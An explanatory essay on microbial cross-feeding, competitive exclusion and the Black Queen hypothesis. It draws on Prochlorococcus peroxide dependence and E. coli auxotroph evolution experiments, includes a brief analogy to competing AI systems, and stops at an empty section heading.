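# Cross-feeding, the Black Queen hypothesis and dependence as a barrier to competitive exclusion

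## Competitive exclusion, leaked products and three possible outcomes

Competitive exclusion occurs when one species eliminates another because the same resource limits both and conditions hold steady. Cross-feeding occurs when one organism uses a substance that another has released. It is one way for competitors to escape exclusion, because a microbe that cannot grow without a vitamin its rival leaks will starve if the rival disappears. *Ecological dependencies and the illusion of cooperation in microbial communities* (Hesse and O'Brien, 2024) reports that only 40 to 65 per cent of the microbial species in the human gut make B vitamins, and that the rest live on what the others release. The Black Queen hypothesis, a theory of how microbes lose functions that their neighbours perform, is one explanation for this dependence.

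### Why two species cannot share one resource

In *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (1960), the ecologist Garrett Hardin summarized the principle as "Complete competitors cannot coexist." He applied it to two populations that do not interbreed, live in the same territory and make their living in exactly the same way. If one multiplies even slightly faster, it will eventually displace the other. Hardin added that no two real populations multiply at precisely the same rate, so one is always faster.

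Hardin illustrates competitive exclusion with a savings bank that has two depositors. One earns 2 per cent compound interest and the other 2.01 per cent. Whenever their joint wealth reaches two million dollars, the bank takes one million, from each in proportion to what he holds. This leaves the ratio between the accounts unchanged, but the difference in interest keeps shifting it, so the second depositor ends up with all the money. If they start with equal deposits and earn interest yearly, he needs roughly 47,000 years to hold 99 per cent. Bacterial generations are much shorter than a year, but the time exclusion takes still matters.

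The same conclusion follows from some short algebra, which Wang and Liu (2019), in *Overcome Competitive Exclusion in Ecosystems*, set out before attacking one of its premises. Let C₁ and C₂ be the numbers of two consumer species and R the amount of the one resource they both eat. Each species grows at a rate f(R) that depends on the resource, and dies at a constant rate D:

dC₁/dt = C₁ × (f₁(R) − D₁)

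dC₂/dt = C₂ × (f₂(R) − D₂)

A species' population holds steady only when its growth balances its deaths. Growth is faster when more of the resource is available, so each species has a single resource level at which the two balance. Both species can hold steady at the same time only if their levels are equal.

In one of Wang and Liu's simulations, both species grow at a rate equal to the resource level R, while the first dies at a rate of 0.0006 per unit of time and the second at 0.0005. These death rates are therefore also the resource levels at which each species breaks even. When the resource is at 0.0006, the first species holds steady, but the second is still growing, and its growing population lowers the resource level. The resource stops falling at 0.0005, where the second species breaks even and the first loses a net 0.0001 of its population per unit of time until none remain. The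 mathematician Vito Volterra had reached this result by 1928, along with its one exception, which occurs when the two break-even levels are exactly equal.

The competitive exclusion principle assumes that growth depends only on the resource. Wang and Liu dropped this assumption by letting two consumers chase the same prey at once, which makes growth also depend on the number of consumers. In their simulations, two species then settled into steady coexistence on one resource, although one died 8 per cent faster than the other. Cross-feeding also breaks the assumption, since a species that feeds on products its rival leaks grows better when the rival is plentiful. Wang and Liu mention cross-feeding among the many ways around exclusion that ecologists have proposed, but object that none of these explains steady coexistence in general, without special parameter values. However, a leaked product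 that a neighbour can eat is itself a resource, so one could say that cross-feeding leaves the principle intact and changes the number of resources.

### The chemostat

The algebra assumes steady conditions, which microbiologists approximate most closely with a chemostat, a stirred culture vessel with fresh medium flowing in and culture flowing out at the same constant rate. Monod in Paris and Novick and Szilard in Chicago invented it simultaneously (Fernández-Martínez, Javelle and Hoskisson, 2024, *Microbial Primer*). The medium contains plenty of every nutrient except one, which limits growth.

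Outflow takes the place of death in the equations above. If F is the flow in litres per hour and V the volume in litres, the dilution rate D = F/V is the fraction of the vessel's volume that the inflow replaces each hour. A population with growth rate μ is steady only when μ = D, so the experimenter sets the culture's steady growth rate by adjusting the pump. If a population cannot grow that fast, the flow washes it out.

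How much nutrient a strain needs to keep up follows from Monod's equation, μ = μmax × s/(Ks + s). Here s is the concentration of the limiting nutrient, μmax the strain's top growth rate, and Ks the concentration at which it grows at half that rate. Putting μ = D and solving for s gives the break-even level:

s = Ks × D/(μmax − D)

In a hypothetical example, strain A can grow at up to 1.0 per hour and reaches half that rate at 2 milligrams of sugar per litre. Strain B can grow at only 0.5 per hour but reaches half that rate at 0.5 milligrams per litre. At a dilution rate of 0.2 per hour, A needs 0.5 milligrams per litre to grow as fast as it is washed out, while B needs about 0.33, so B wins despite its lower maximum growth rate. At a dilution rate of 0.4, A needs about 1.33 and B needs 2.0, so A wins. They tie only at a dilution rate of exactly one third. The better competitor therefore depends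 on the dilution rate, but at almost every rate only one strain survives.

Rabbers, van Heerden and colleagues (2015), in *Metabolism at Evolutionary Optimal States*, describe how a mutant takes over a chemostat. The resident strain has lowered the nutrient to the level at which it grows just fast enough to replace the cells lost in the outflow. A mutant that can break even at a lower level therefore grows faster than it washes out. As the mutant multiplies, the nutrient falls further, the resident's growth rate drops below the dilution rate, and the resident washes out. In one yeast experiment they review, residual glucose fell progressively over 200 generations as the cells' glucose transporter became better at working on scarce sugar. But they also cite models in which several genotypes persist in a chemostat, given enough mutation and a trade-off such as that between fast and efficient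 growth.

### The paradox of the plankton

Many species of phytoplankton, the drifting microscopic algae, live side by side in open water, where competitive exclusion should leave only one. They mostly need the same few things: light, carbon dioxide, and dissolved nitrogen, phosphorus and other minerals. Turbulence mixes the water, and in summer nutrients are so scarce that competition must be severe. Hutchinson (1961) gave this puzzle its name in *The Paradox of the Plankton*.

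Hutchinson's own main answer compared how long one species needs to displace another with how long the environment takes to change. In fairly constant conditions, one bacterial species may displace another before anything changes. Birds and mammals displace each other so slowly that each competitor has to cope with the whole range of seasons anyway. Organisms that reproduce over days or weeks fall in between, and the season may change to the leading species' disadvantage before it has excluded the others. Hutchinson saw a difficulty with this explanation. If changing conditions alone determined the outcome, species ought often to die out by chance, but the sediments of Linsley Pond in Connecticut contain the same dominant diatoms (algae with glassy shells) over centuries or millennia.

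In the same paper, Hutchinson noted that some phytoplankton need vitamins and others do not. A species that competes more efficiently overall but needs a vitamin can coexist stably with a less efficient species that makes the vitamin in excess. Hutchinson thought it "reasonably certain" that this happens in nature, but doubted that such effects could ever explain the coexistence of tens of species.

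Hutchinson still did not give up the principle. It follows from its assumptions, so where its conclusion fails, at least one assumption must be false, and ecologists can look for it. Hardin had defended the same approach, while admitting that it can look circular because ecologists who find two species coexisting simply go back and search for a difference they had missed. Experiments do not settle the matter cleanly either. For more than a decade, Thomas Park and collaborators kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. One species always died out, but under some fixed conditions, which one died out varied.

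### Three forms of cross-feeding

In 1892 the botanist Marshall Ward found that the "ginger-beer plant", the lumpy mass that ferments ginger beer, was a partnership of yeast and bacteria that exchanged substances. The British biologist Hermann Reinheimer coined "cross-feeding" in 1921 for exchanges between kingdoms of life, and later writers broadened the term, according to D'Souza, Shitut and colleagues (2018), in *Ecology and evolution of metabolic cross-feeding interactions in bacteria*. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthen or Weaken*, list three forms: the use of by-products, costly provisioning (which they call "cooperative cross-feeding") and cross-protection.

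By-product use is the simplest form of cross-feeding. Bifidobacteria in the gut excrete lactate, which they cannot break down any further, and *Eubacterium hallii* feeds on it. Smith, Shorten and colleagues (2019), in *The Classification and Evolution of Bacterial Cross-Feeding*, use this as their example of feeding on true waste, which does not harm the producer. A producer is harmed when a neighbour takes something the producer could still have used. *Bifidobacterium bifidum* breaks down mucus outside its cell, and some of the freed sugar reaches its relative *Bifidobacterium breve*. When the two are grown together, *B. breve* does better than it does alone and *B. bifidum* does worse.

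In costly provisioning, an organism spends resources making more of a substance than it needs, which benefits a partner. Smith and colleagues describe engineered strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, each unable to make one amino acid and altered to overproduce another. Overproduction put a strain at a disadvantage against its unaltered ancestor, but many pairs in which each strain overproduced the amino acid the other lacked grew well together. D'Souza and colleagues regard one-way costly provisioning as a hypothetical case that natural selection should strongly disfavour.

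The two forms can look identical because in both, one species grows better near another. Hesse and O'Brien use a borrowed comparison to distinguish them. Elephant dung feeds dung beetles, but elephants did not evolve to produce dung for the beetles' sake. Calling a trait cooperative requires evidence that selection favoured it at least partly because of its effect on the recipient, and reports of cooperation between microbial species typically do not include such evidence.

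In cross-protection, one strain removes a toxin from the environment. It secretes enzymes that break the toxin down, so cells without the enzymes can live nearby. Hesse and O'Brien point out that a cell that takes in the toxin and neutralises it internally has the same effect on its surroundings. "Feeding" is a loose term for this because no food is exchanged, but the protected cells still depend on their protectors.

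### Auxotrophs, prototrophs, helpers and beneficiaries

A prototroph can make every organic compound it needs to grow, while an auxotroph cannot make at least one of them. Ordinary laboratory *E. coli* is a prototroph and can live on a sugar and mineral salts. Smith and colleagues cite an experiment with several *E. coli* strains, each engineered to be unable to make one essential amino acid. No strain grew alone, but certain pairs grew together because each partner released the amino acid the other was missing. This kind of dependence is called obligate because the strains cannot grow at all without a partner.

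Helper and beneficiary are wider terms that apply to any leaky function, meaning one whose benefit partly escapes to neighbours. A helper still performs the function, while a beneficiary has lost it and relies on helpers. For example, the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* builds biofilms, slimy layers that shield cells from antibiotics and immune attack. The cells that secrete the biofilm's sugary scaffold are helpers, and the non-producing cells that shelter in it are beneficiaries. These beneficiaries need not be auxotrophs, because they rely on helpers for shelter rather than for a nutrient. An organism can also be both, as each *E. coli* strain in the amino-acid pairs is, supplying one amino acid and receiving another. The term "helper" does not imply generosity, and Hesse and O'Brien describe helpers as passive organisms left with a function that others have lost.

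A beneficiary depends less on a particular helper when it can more easily get the same thing elsewhere, a property called substitutability. For example, an amino acid auxotroph needs no partner in a broth that supplies the amino acids it can't make.

Biologists disagree about how common such dependence is in nature. By some estimates, up to 99.9 per cent of bacterial species will not grow in the laboratory, though some will grow if researchers add neighbouring bacteria or just their secretions. This could mean that many species depend on others, or that microbiologists have not yet found the right growth medium. Direct tests have typically found dependence to be extremely rare, but Hesse and O'Brien report the objection that these tests use bacteria that already grow in culture, which excludes those most likely to be dependent.

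### Elimination, dependence or fusion

When two organisms compete for one resource, one can eliminate the other. Both can also persist as separate lineages, with at least one relying on the other. Or they can fuse into a single organism that reproduces and undergoes selection as a unit.

A single culture can show two of these outcomes, coexistence with cross-feeding and the elimination of a competitor. In a long-running experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988, *E. coli* grow in flasks of glucose medium, and the experimenters regularly move a sample to fresh medium. Smith and colleagues describe one population, founded from a single clone, that came to contain two types, L and S. L grows faster on glucose, and S does better once the glucose has run out. S also grows faster on glucose when the medium contains L's secretions. L arose first and did not drive out the ancestral strain, apparently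 because L released some substance that the ancestor could use. S then evolved from that ancestor, and L and S together outcompeted it. The two types have coexisted for more than 12,000 generations since S was first isolated. S can still grow without L, so its dependence is partial. The repeated shift between abundant and exhausted glucose probably also helps them coexist, and a chemostat would remove that shift.

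Fusion differs from lasting dependence because the partners no longer have separate fates, and there is one fewer competitor although neither drove the other out. The two outcomes are easy to confuse because both partners are still physically present after fusion. Mitochondria, which descend from free-living bacteria, are the textbook example of fusion. Luo and colleagues consider it an open question whether cross-feeding partners in general can make that transition.

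People who ask where a world of many powerful AI systems would end up consider similar outcomes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "singleton" for a single decision-making agency at the highest level, while in a multipolar outcome several independent powers persist. If AI systems compete for the same chips, electricity and customers, a small lasting advantage might compound as it does in Hardin's bank until one system, or its owner, holds everything. Dependence might slow or stop this, since a system that relies on another's outputs or services would lose something by eliminating it. So far this is only an analogy, because the algebra describes populations with fixed growth curves, and an AI developer may be able to build for itself what it used to get from a rival. Dependence might also lead systems to merge, which could produce a singleton without eliminating any of them.

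## Why a species gives up a function that its neighbours perform

Morris, Lenski and Zinser (2012) proposed in *The Black Queen Hypothesis* that natural selection can favour the loss of a gene when neighbours already perform its function. Their starting point was *Prochlorococcus*, the most abundant photosynthetic organism in the ocean, which has little defence against a poison that forms in the water around it.

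### Prochlorococcus and hydrogen peroxide

Hydrogen peroxide, which is toxic to cells, forms when sunlight acts on dissolved organic matter. Many bacteria destroy it with catalase-peroxidase, an enzyme encoded by the gene *katG*. None of the *Prochlorococcus* genomes available in 2012 contained *katG*, although most genomes of its close relative *Synechococcus* did. Morris and colleagues consider the simplest explanation to be that the common ancestor of the two had the gene and *Prochlorococcus* lost it. Bacteria can also acquire genes from organisms other than their parents, a process called horizontal gene transfer. *katG* moves readily between species this way, and *Prochlorococcus* seems as prone to such transfer as many other bacteria, so some strain would probably have regained the gene if it gave a net advantage.

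Morris, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Dependence of the Cyanobacterium Prochlorococcus on Hydrogen Peroxide Scavenging Microbes*, tested how *Prochlorococcus* fares without its neighbours. They filtered the microbes out of surface water from 11 places in the Atlantic and Pacific and left the water in sunlight for a day. Peroxide rose from about 0.1 to an average of 0.8 micromoles per litre. In the laboratory, that concentration was lethal to all three types of *Prochlorococcus* that live in the surface layer. In one strain, more than 99 per cent of the cells had disappeared after two days. The same strains survived at least ten times that concentration when grown with *Alteromonas*, a marine bacterium that lives on organic matter.

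To test whether *Alteromonas* was feeding *Prochlorococcus* rather than protecting it, the team kept *Alteromonas* in the growth medium for a day, then filtered it out before adding *Prochlorococcus*, which grew well. The benefit vanished when they also restored the original amount of peroxide. Peroxide removal therefore accounts for the effect in this experiment, although *Alteromonas* may help in other ways too. *Vesicle-associated exudates from Alteromonas enhance growth and survival of Prochlorococcus* (2026) reports that substances *Alteromonas* releases are also beneficial.

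This cross-protection is a side effect. Peroxide crosses cell membranes about as easily as water does, so *Alteromonas* cannot remove it from its own cells without also lowering the level around its neighbours.

### The queen of spades

The Black Queen hypothesis is named after the queen of spades in Hearts, a card game in which players try to score as few points as possible. The queen is worth as many points as all the other cards together, so everyone tries to avoid it, but someone has to take it. Morris and colleagues see peroxide removal in the same way. Any one lineage saves resources by becoming a beneficiary, but the community needs the function, so some lineages have to remain helpers. The name also plays on the Red Queen hypothesis, an older theory that species must keep evolving just to hold their own against their enemies.

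The hypothesis rests on four conditions:

- The product is expensive in energy or nutrients.
- Only a fraction of the community makes it.
- Enough of it leaks out for other species to use.
- The whole community needs it, and not just the producer.

The Black Queen hypothesis is meant to explain why only a fraction of the community makes the product, so that fact can't count as independent evidence for it.

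Nitrogen fixation, which turns nitrogen gas into a form that cells can use, seems to fit the Black Queen hypothesis. It is among the most energy-intensive things a cell can do, and some of the fixed nitrogen escapes to other organisms. A shortage of usable nitrogen limits growth in many environments, yet nitrogen-fixing species make up less than 1 per cent of the ocean's cyanobacteria, the group that includes *Prochlorococcus*. *Pelagibacter*, the most abundant ocean bacterium that lives on organic matter, may be another example. It has lost the genes for making usable sulphur from sulphate and relies on a sulphur compound that phytoplankton release. The *Pelagibacter* genome that Morris and colleagues examined also lacks a catalase gene. In some surface waters *Pelagibacter* and *Prochlorococcus* together make up half or more of all microbes, which would leave a minority to keep peroxide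 levels low for the whole community.

Leakiness can itself evolve, which limits where the hypothesis applies. If a cell can reduce the leak, for example by changing how it pumps a product in or out, strains that leak less should displace those that leak more, unless the leakier strains get some benefit in return. Peroxide removal does not have this problem, because diffusion means that a cell removing peroxide unavoidably helps its neighbours to some degree.

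### When the saving exceeds the cost

Whether a loss spreads depends on two quantities, the benefit of dropping the function and the cost of being without it. The benefit B is the share of a scarce nutrient that the mutant saves:

B = (QA − QM)/QA

QA is the amount of the limiting nutrient that the ancestor needs to build one cell, and QM is the amount the mutant needs. If the ancestor needs 1,000 units of iron and the mutant needs 998, B is 0.002, or 0.2 per cent.

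Losing catalase-peroxidase, which contains iron, would save a *Prochlorococcus* cell an estimated 0.2 per cent of its iron. Nobody measured this saving directly. In their 2011 paper, Morris and colleagues estimated that a cell has about 75 copies of the enzyme by scaling the copy number of an average *E. coli* protein down to the volume of a *Prochlorococcus* cell. By the same method, losing the enzyme would save 0.14 per cent of the cell's phosphorus and 0.05 per cent of its nitrogen, so the benefit of the mutation depends on which nutrient is scarce.

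The cost depends on how much of the function the mutant still has access to, which is k:

k = k₀ + Σ (Nᵢ × Lᵢ × kᵢ)

Here k₀ is whatever activity the mutant itself retains. The sum runs over all S strains in the community, from i = 1 to S. For each strain, Nᵢ is its density, kᵢ is the rate at which one of its cells performs the function, and Lᵢ is its leakiness, meaning the proportion of that activity that benefits others. The cost C is then the proportion of its top growth rate that the mutant forgoes:

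C = (μM − μ)/μM = (kM − k)(μM − μ₀)/(μM × kM)

The mutant grows at rate μ. Its growth rate is μ₀ when none of the function is available and reaches its maximum, μM, when the function is at level kM. The formula assumes that growth rises linearly from μ₀ to μM as the available level, k, rises from zero to kM. If the mutant cannot survive without the function, μ₀ is zero and the cost reduces to (kM − k)/kM, the fraction of the necessary help that is missing.

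A loss spreads when B exceeds C. If B is 0.2 per cent and the mutant would die alone, k must be more than 99.8 per cent of kM, so the neighbours must provide almost all of the function. Suppose the mutant needs 100 units of protection and produces none itself. If there are 1,000 helpers per millilitre, each producing 0.2 units with a leakiness of one half, they supply exactly 100 units and C is zero. If 1 per cent of the helpers die, the mutant gets 99 units and C rises to 1 per cent, five times B. For a function that takes more resources to perform, B would be larger, so the loss could still spread with a larger shortfall.

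Real responses need not be linear. In the 2011 experiments, up to 0.2 micromoles of peroxide per litre did little harm to *Prochlorococcus* at natural densities, while 0.4 or more killed many cells. In such cases, losing the function does almost no harm until helpers become scarce, and then the harm rises steeply. Morris and colleagues expect their general conclusions to hold despite such complications. Single-cell experiments on *E. coli* in *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities* (2026) also point to a threshold. Mutants that could not make an amino acid gained an advantage only when their neighbours leaked enough of it or the experimenters supplied it.

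As more cells drop the function, the sum in the formula for k shrinks and a further loss becomes more harmful. Morris and colleagues predict that losses will continue in every species until a further loss would bring no net benefit to any of them. If only the ancestor performs the function for the mutant, the two can coexist. But if unrelated species supply enough of the function and do not compete with either, the mutant should drive its ancestor extinct. So becoming dependent does not in general protect an organism's closest competitor from exclusion, because both may have access to the same outside help.

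### A small saving in a very large population

Morris and colleagues calculated how fast a saving of 0.2 per cent would spread. They assumed that *Prochlorococcus* cells double once a day, a growth rate of ln 2, or about 0.69 per day, and that the saving raises growth in proportion. The mutant gains on its ancestor at Bμ = 0.002 × 0.69, or about 0.0014 per day. They estimated the world population at 10²⁵ cells by assuming 10,000 cells per millilitre in the top ten metres of water over a quarter of the Earth's surface.

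If the mutation starts in one cell, the ratio of mutants to ancestors starts at 1 to 10²⁵ and has to reach 99 to 1. It grows exponentially, so the time required is a logarithm divided by the rate:

t = ln(99 × 10²⁵)/0.0014 ≈ 62.2/0.0014 ≈ 44,400 days

That is about 122 years, consistent with the paper's figure of fewer than 125. The mutant would make up less than 1 per cent of the population for about the first 103 years, then rise from 1 per cent to 99 per cent in about 18 years.

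The calculation treats the ocean as well mixed, which it isn't, and assumes that help from neighbours never runs short. It also ignores chance, which eliminates most new mutants with such a slight advantage while they are still rare. But a population of 10²⁵ would produce the same mutation repeatedly, so this omission matters less than it would in a small population.

### Altruism and cheating

*Alteromonas* looks like an altruist that uses iron and energy to help unrelated organisms. The standard account of how altruism evolves is Hamilton's rule, under which selection favours a costly act when rB > C. In this rule, B is the benefit to the recipient, C is the cost to the altruist, and r is their genetic relatedness. For full siblings, r is one half, so selection favours an act that costs the altruist one offspring if it gives the recipient more than two extra.

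Hamilton's rule can explain much of the sharing among microbes, because a cell that divides without moving away ends up surrounded by its clones, which receive most of what it leaks. Morris, writing for BEACON, an evolution research centre, points out that turbulence leaves almost no such clusters in the open ocean. Yet many ocean microbes depend on unrelated cells.

The Black Queen formulas compare what a cell saves by giving up a function with what it loses, regardless of how closely it is related to its neighbours. A helper keeps performing the function because it would do worse without it. The function need not be a net burden to the helper because, as Hesse and O'Brien note, it has to burden only the organism that might drop it. For example, a cell benefits from expelling a surplus compound before it builds up to toxic levels, and a neighbour that can absorb the compound saves the resources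 needed to make it. Relatedness and spatial structure can still affect which lineages lose a function and how much of it remains available.

Beneficiaries resemble cheaters, a term biologists usually reserve for mutants that stop contributing to something their own species does collectively and harm the contributors by doing so. In the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*, for example, cells gather into a fruiting body, where most of them have to form the structure that lets the rest disperse as spores. Mutants that rarely help build it produce more than their share of spores, and as they spread, the whole population can produce fewer.

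Morris and colleagues argue that a beneficiary harms its helpers only if the same resource limits both. They accept that "cheater" may fit a mutant that is first spreading among its own ancestors, where the same resource probably does limit both. It probably doesn't limit both *Prochlorococcus* and bacteria like *Alteromonas*, because *Prochlorococcus* makes organic carbon from carbon dioxide and the bacteria eat organic carbon. If losing *katG* let *Prochlorococcus* grow faster, its helpers may even have ended up with more food, though this remains a conjecture.

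### Selection or genetic drift

A species can also lose a gene without benefiting from the loss. Genetic drift, which is random change in how common a gene is, can remove even useful genes from a small population. Bacteria that live inside insects or other hosts lose many genes this way because only a few cells pass from one host to the next. A lineage that loses a gene by drift may depend on its neighbours just as much as one that benefited from the loss, but the comparison of B with C does not explain how its dependence arose.

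Morris and colleagues thought that selection had almost certainly shrunk the genome of *Prochlorococcus*, because its population is so large. Zhang, Hellweger and Luo (2024), in *Genome reduction occurred in early Prochlorococcus*, object that the genome shrank long ago and that the population's size today is a poor guide to its size then. They place the main reduction during the "Snowball Earth" glaciations, more than 600 million years ago, when *Prochlorococcus* may have survived only in scattered refuges in the ice.

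The evidence comes from mutations that replace one amino acid in a protein with another. Replacements with a chemically dissimilar amino acid tend to do more harm than replacements with a similar one, and lineages descended from the ancestor in which the genome shrank carry an excess of the more harmful kind. In simulations, such an excess appeared only when the effective population size, which measures how exposed a population is to drift, fell to somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000 or below. Drift that strong is typical of bacteria that live inside hosts.

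Other researchers find that selection was strong. Sun and Blanchard (2014), in *Strong Genome-Wide Selection Early in the Evolution of Prochlorococcus*, reconstructed the gene losses from 18 genomes and found strong selection against harmful mutations when many of the genes disappeared. Caceres, Krasovec and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of cellular nutrient economy on the evolution of genome size*, calculated the advantage of a shorter genome from the phosphorus and nitrogen in DNA. They concluded that selection outweighs drift in phytoplankton with low nutrient requirements.

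Even if Zhang and colleagues are right about the genome as a whole, drift may not have removed *katG*. The earliest branch of *Prochlorococcus* split off before the main reduction, and the strain that the 2011 team tested from that branch lacks catalase. Unless the gene disappeared more than once, it was lost before the reduction. Also, as a rule of thumb, drift overwhelms an advantage smaller than about one divided by the effective population size. At an effective size of 10,000, this threshold is 0.01 per cent, and the estimated iron saving is twenty times larger.

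Drift may have played a larger part in the losses that followed. The early-branching strain can grow at 0.8 micromoles of peroxide per litre, a concentration that kills the surface types that evolved later, so *Prochlorococcus* must have lost further defences after the catalase gene, *katG*. It lost them around the time of the main genome reduction. In 2011, Morris and colleagues acknowledged that drift could have removed even *katG*.

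More genome comparisons may not settle why a species gives up a function that its neighbours perform. Hesse and O'Brien note that most evidence for Black Queen evolution comes from such retrospective comparisons, which often don't show whether a dependence began with the loss of a gene or with the gain of one that let a species use its neighbour's products. *Microbial cross-feeding stabilized by segregation of a dependent mutant* (2025) reports that most studies have used engineered mutants, and that few have directly observed beneficiaries arise and spread on their own during long-term cross-feeding.

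### Who ends up as the helper

A player in Hearts can also win by shooting the moon, a risky strategy of taking every card that scores points, including the queen of spades. Morris and colleagues suggest that, similarly, species that are already helpers for one function could become more likely to evolve into helpers for others.

Their reasoning follows from the formula for B, which expresses the saving as a share of everything the cell needs. Once a lineage has dropped one function, it needs less in total, so the next saving of the same size is a larger share. Losses should therefore speed up in beneficiaries, while helpers become less likely to produce successful beneficiaries. The community would end up with a large majority of stripped-down specialists and a small, perhaps more varied group of helpers that retain many functions. These helpers would need a lot of resources, but the community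 could not easily do without them.

The effect is very weak for functions that use as few resources as catalase. A second saving of the same size would be worth 0.2004 per cent instead of 0.2, and the lineage would have to shed a third of its total requirement before the figure reached 0.3 per cent. Shooting the moon seems plausible only for functions that use many resources or after a great many losses, and Morris and colleagues present it as speculation.

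Fullmer, Soucy and Gogarten (2015), in *The pan-genome as a shared genomic resource*, describe a different end point. In their "strong" version of the hypothesis, every cell has lost some leaky functions and kept others, so each is both a helper and a beneficiary. A single cell could not then found a new population, and several types would have to arrive together. The paper cites an estimate that a *Prochlorococcus* cell has about 2,000 genes while the whole group has about 58,000. This shows that gene content varies enormously between cells, but not that the cells need one another's genes.

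Bacteria such as *Alteromonas* were the early candidates for the helper that protects *Prochlorococcus* from peroxide. Calfee, Bowden and Zinser (2025), in *Rival phytoplankton contribute to the cross protection of Prochlorococcus from oxidative stress*, showed that some of its direct competitors protect it too. They raised the peroxide in steps over a day, as sunlight does, to about 0.8 micromoles per litre. More than 99.9 per cent of the *Prochlorococcus* died when it was alone, but about a tenth survived when *Synechococcus* was present. Two species of tiny algae gave similar protection at slightly lower peroxide doses. *Alteromonas* prevented the deaths.

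How much of the ocean's hydrogen peroxide *Synechococcus* and algae remove depends on how many other bacteria also remove it. With 100,000 *Alteromonas*-like cells per millilitre, Calfee and colleagues estimate that these bacteria remove the vast majority of the peroxide. With 10,000, *Synechococcus* and the algae together remove just over half. This assumes that all the *Synechococcus* cells have catalase, which some strains lack. Counting catalase genes would not show how much each group removes, because other enzymes also destroy peroxide. *Metagenomics reveals that detoxification systems are underrepresented in marine bacterial communities* (2014) reports that catalases were almost absent from the communities it surveyed, but peroxidases were 1.6 times as common as expected.

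The finding weakens the idea that helpers lose nothing by helping. Calfee and colleagues describe two disadvantages for *Synechococcus*, which uses scarce nutrients to make the enzyme and thereby keeps a more numerous competitor alive. McCullough and Talmy (2026) quantify the competition in *Resource competition modeling suggests hydrogen peroxide determines competitive outcomes among oligotrophic cyanobacteria*. In their model, *Prochlorococcus* can sustain itself on less ammonium than *Synechococcus* when there is no peroxide, and so excludes it. At about 0.08 micromoles of peroxide per litre, a level that occurs in the open ocean, the advantage switches to *Synechococcus*, but *Synechococcus* helps *Prochlorococcus* regain it by removing peroxide.

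*Synechococcus* alone could not sustain *Prochlorococcus*. In the model, the two coexist without bacteria only when there are more than a million *Synechococcus* cells per millilitre, and observed densities rarely exceed 50,000. With realistic numbers of *Alteromonas*-like bacteria, *Prochlorococcus* survives. *Prochlorococcus* depends on the removal of peroxide, but species other than *Synechococcus* can remove it, so this dependence does little to protect *Synechococcus* from exclusion.

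## Experiments on when losing a function pays

A bacterium that can get a nutrient from outside may grow faster once it loses the genes for making it. *Less is more* (D'Souza, Waschina and colleagues, 2014) tested this with 20 engineered auxotrophs, each unable to make one amino acid, vitamin or nucleobase (a building block of DNA and RNA). When the medium contained the missing nutrient, nearly all of them outgrew their prototrophic parents, by around 13 per cent, and the advantage depended on the nutrient's concentration. The experimenters had supplied both the mutations and the nutrients, so the study did not show whether such mutants spread unaided or whether neighbours leak enough to feed them. Those questions are harder to test, and experiments on them have given different answers.

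### Two thousand generations with and without amino acids

In *Experimental Evolution of Metabolic Dependency in Bacteria*, D'Souza and Kost (2016) let prototrophic *E. coli* evolve for 2,000 generations in a medium of fructose and mineral salts. Eight populations also received all 20 amino acids, and eight received none. Every day they moved about 1,000 cells from each population to fresh medium, where the cells multiplied to about a million. That takes ten doublings, so the experiment lasted some 200 days.

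At several points in the experiment, D'Souza and Kost took 1,000 colonies from each population and copied them onto plates without amino acids to look for auxotrophs. Any colony that failed to grow there was an auxotroph. They then tested the auxotrophs on plates that each lacked a single amino acid to find out which amino acids they needed.

The supplied populations had no detectable auxotrophs during the first 500 generations. Auxotrophs were present in four of the eight populations after 1,000 generations, in two after 1,500 and in six after 2,000. By then an auxotroph needed ten amino acids on average, and some needed all 20. Auxotrophs made up only 0.6 to 7.5 per cent of the cells in those six populations. In one population they fell from 5.7 per cent of the cells at generation 1,500 to an undetectable level at generation 2,000.

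Only one of the eight auxotrophs that D'Souza and Kost sequenced had lost genes for making an amino acid (proline). Damage to regulatory genes, which can shut down several pathways at once, seems to have been a more common cause of auxotrophy, so the need for ten amino acids probably didn't result from ten separate losses.

The auxotrophs outcompeted the ancestor when the medium contained amino acids, but fell behind it otherwise. This doesn't show conclusively that the losses were beneficial, because the auxotrophs had also picked up other mutations, and prototrophs from the same flasks beat the ancestor too. D'Souza and Kost ran a cleaner test by putting 13 mutations into the ancestor one at a time. Seven caused auxotrophy, and four of those seven raised fitness when amino acids were present. The other three may have helped only in combination with other mutations, or may have spread because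 they arose in a cell that was doing well for another reason.

The auxotrophs' fitness advantage depended on their being rare, so it would not necessarily let them take over. When they started at a ratio of one to 100 prototrophs, their share of the population grew, but the gain shrank as they became more common. Auxotrophs also began growing sooner each day than prototrophs. They stopped sooner too, probably because they had exhausted the amino acids in the medium.

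Auxotrophs also appeared in three of the eight unsupplied populations, at about 1 or 2 per cent of the cells. They typically needed only one or two amino acids and could not grow alone, so they must have lived on what the prototrophs around them released. They too increased in frequency when rare, but they lost to the ancestor when the two started in equal numbers. Leakage could therefore sustain a few auxotrophs, but it could not make them better competitors in general.

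### Single cells living on leakage

Ramesh and colleagues, in *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities*, followed individual cells instead of whole flasks. They used three kinds of *E. coli* auxotroph, each unable to make one amino acid (methionine, proline or tryptophan). The cells grew in chambers 40 micrometres wide and less than one micrometre deep, with fresh medium flowing past two sides. Each chamber started with roughly nine wild-type (unaltered) cells for every auxotroph. A microscope photographed the cells every five minutes for about 12 hours.

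When leakage was the only source of the missing amino acid, the wild type grew at 0.70 per hour and the auxotrophs at 0.23. When the team added the amino acid to the medium, the auxotrophs grew at 0.90 per hour and the wild type at 0.84. Losing the gene was therefore an advantage when the amino acid was supplied, but neighbouring cells leaked far too little for the auxotrophs to benefit. The three kinds of auxotroph grew about equally fast in each condition, although some amino acids take far more resources to make than others.

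Auxotrophs also slowed each other's growth. Daughter cells stay next to their mother, so a mutant that is rare in the whole population soon becomes common in its own neighbourhood, where every auxotroph takes up the leaked amino acid and none adds to it. Ramesh and colleagues measured the share of auxotrophs within 5 micrometres of each cell. When that share rose by 10 per cent, an auxotroph's growth fell by 7 to 12 per cent, depending on the amino acid. Growing among clones means that a helper's leaked amino acids go to its relatives, while a beneficiary has to compete with its relatives for them.

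Wild-type cells grew slightly more slowly near auxotrophs too. They normally reabsorb some of the amino acid they leak, and auxotrophs probably take it up first. Clustering had no effect on either type's growth once the medium contained the amino acid.

### The leakage threshold

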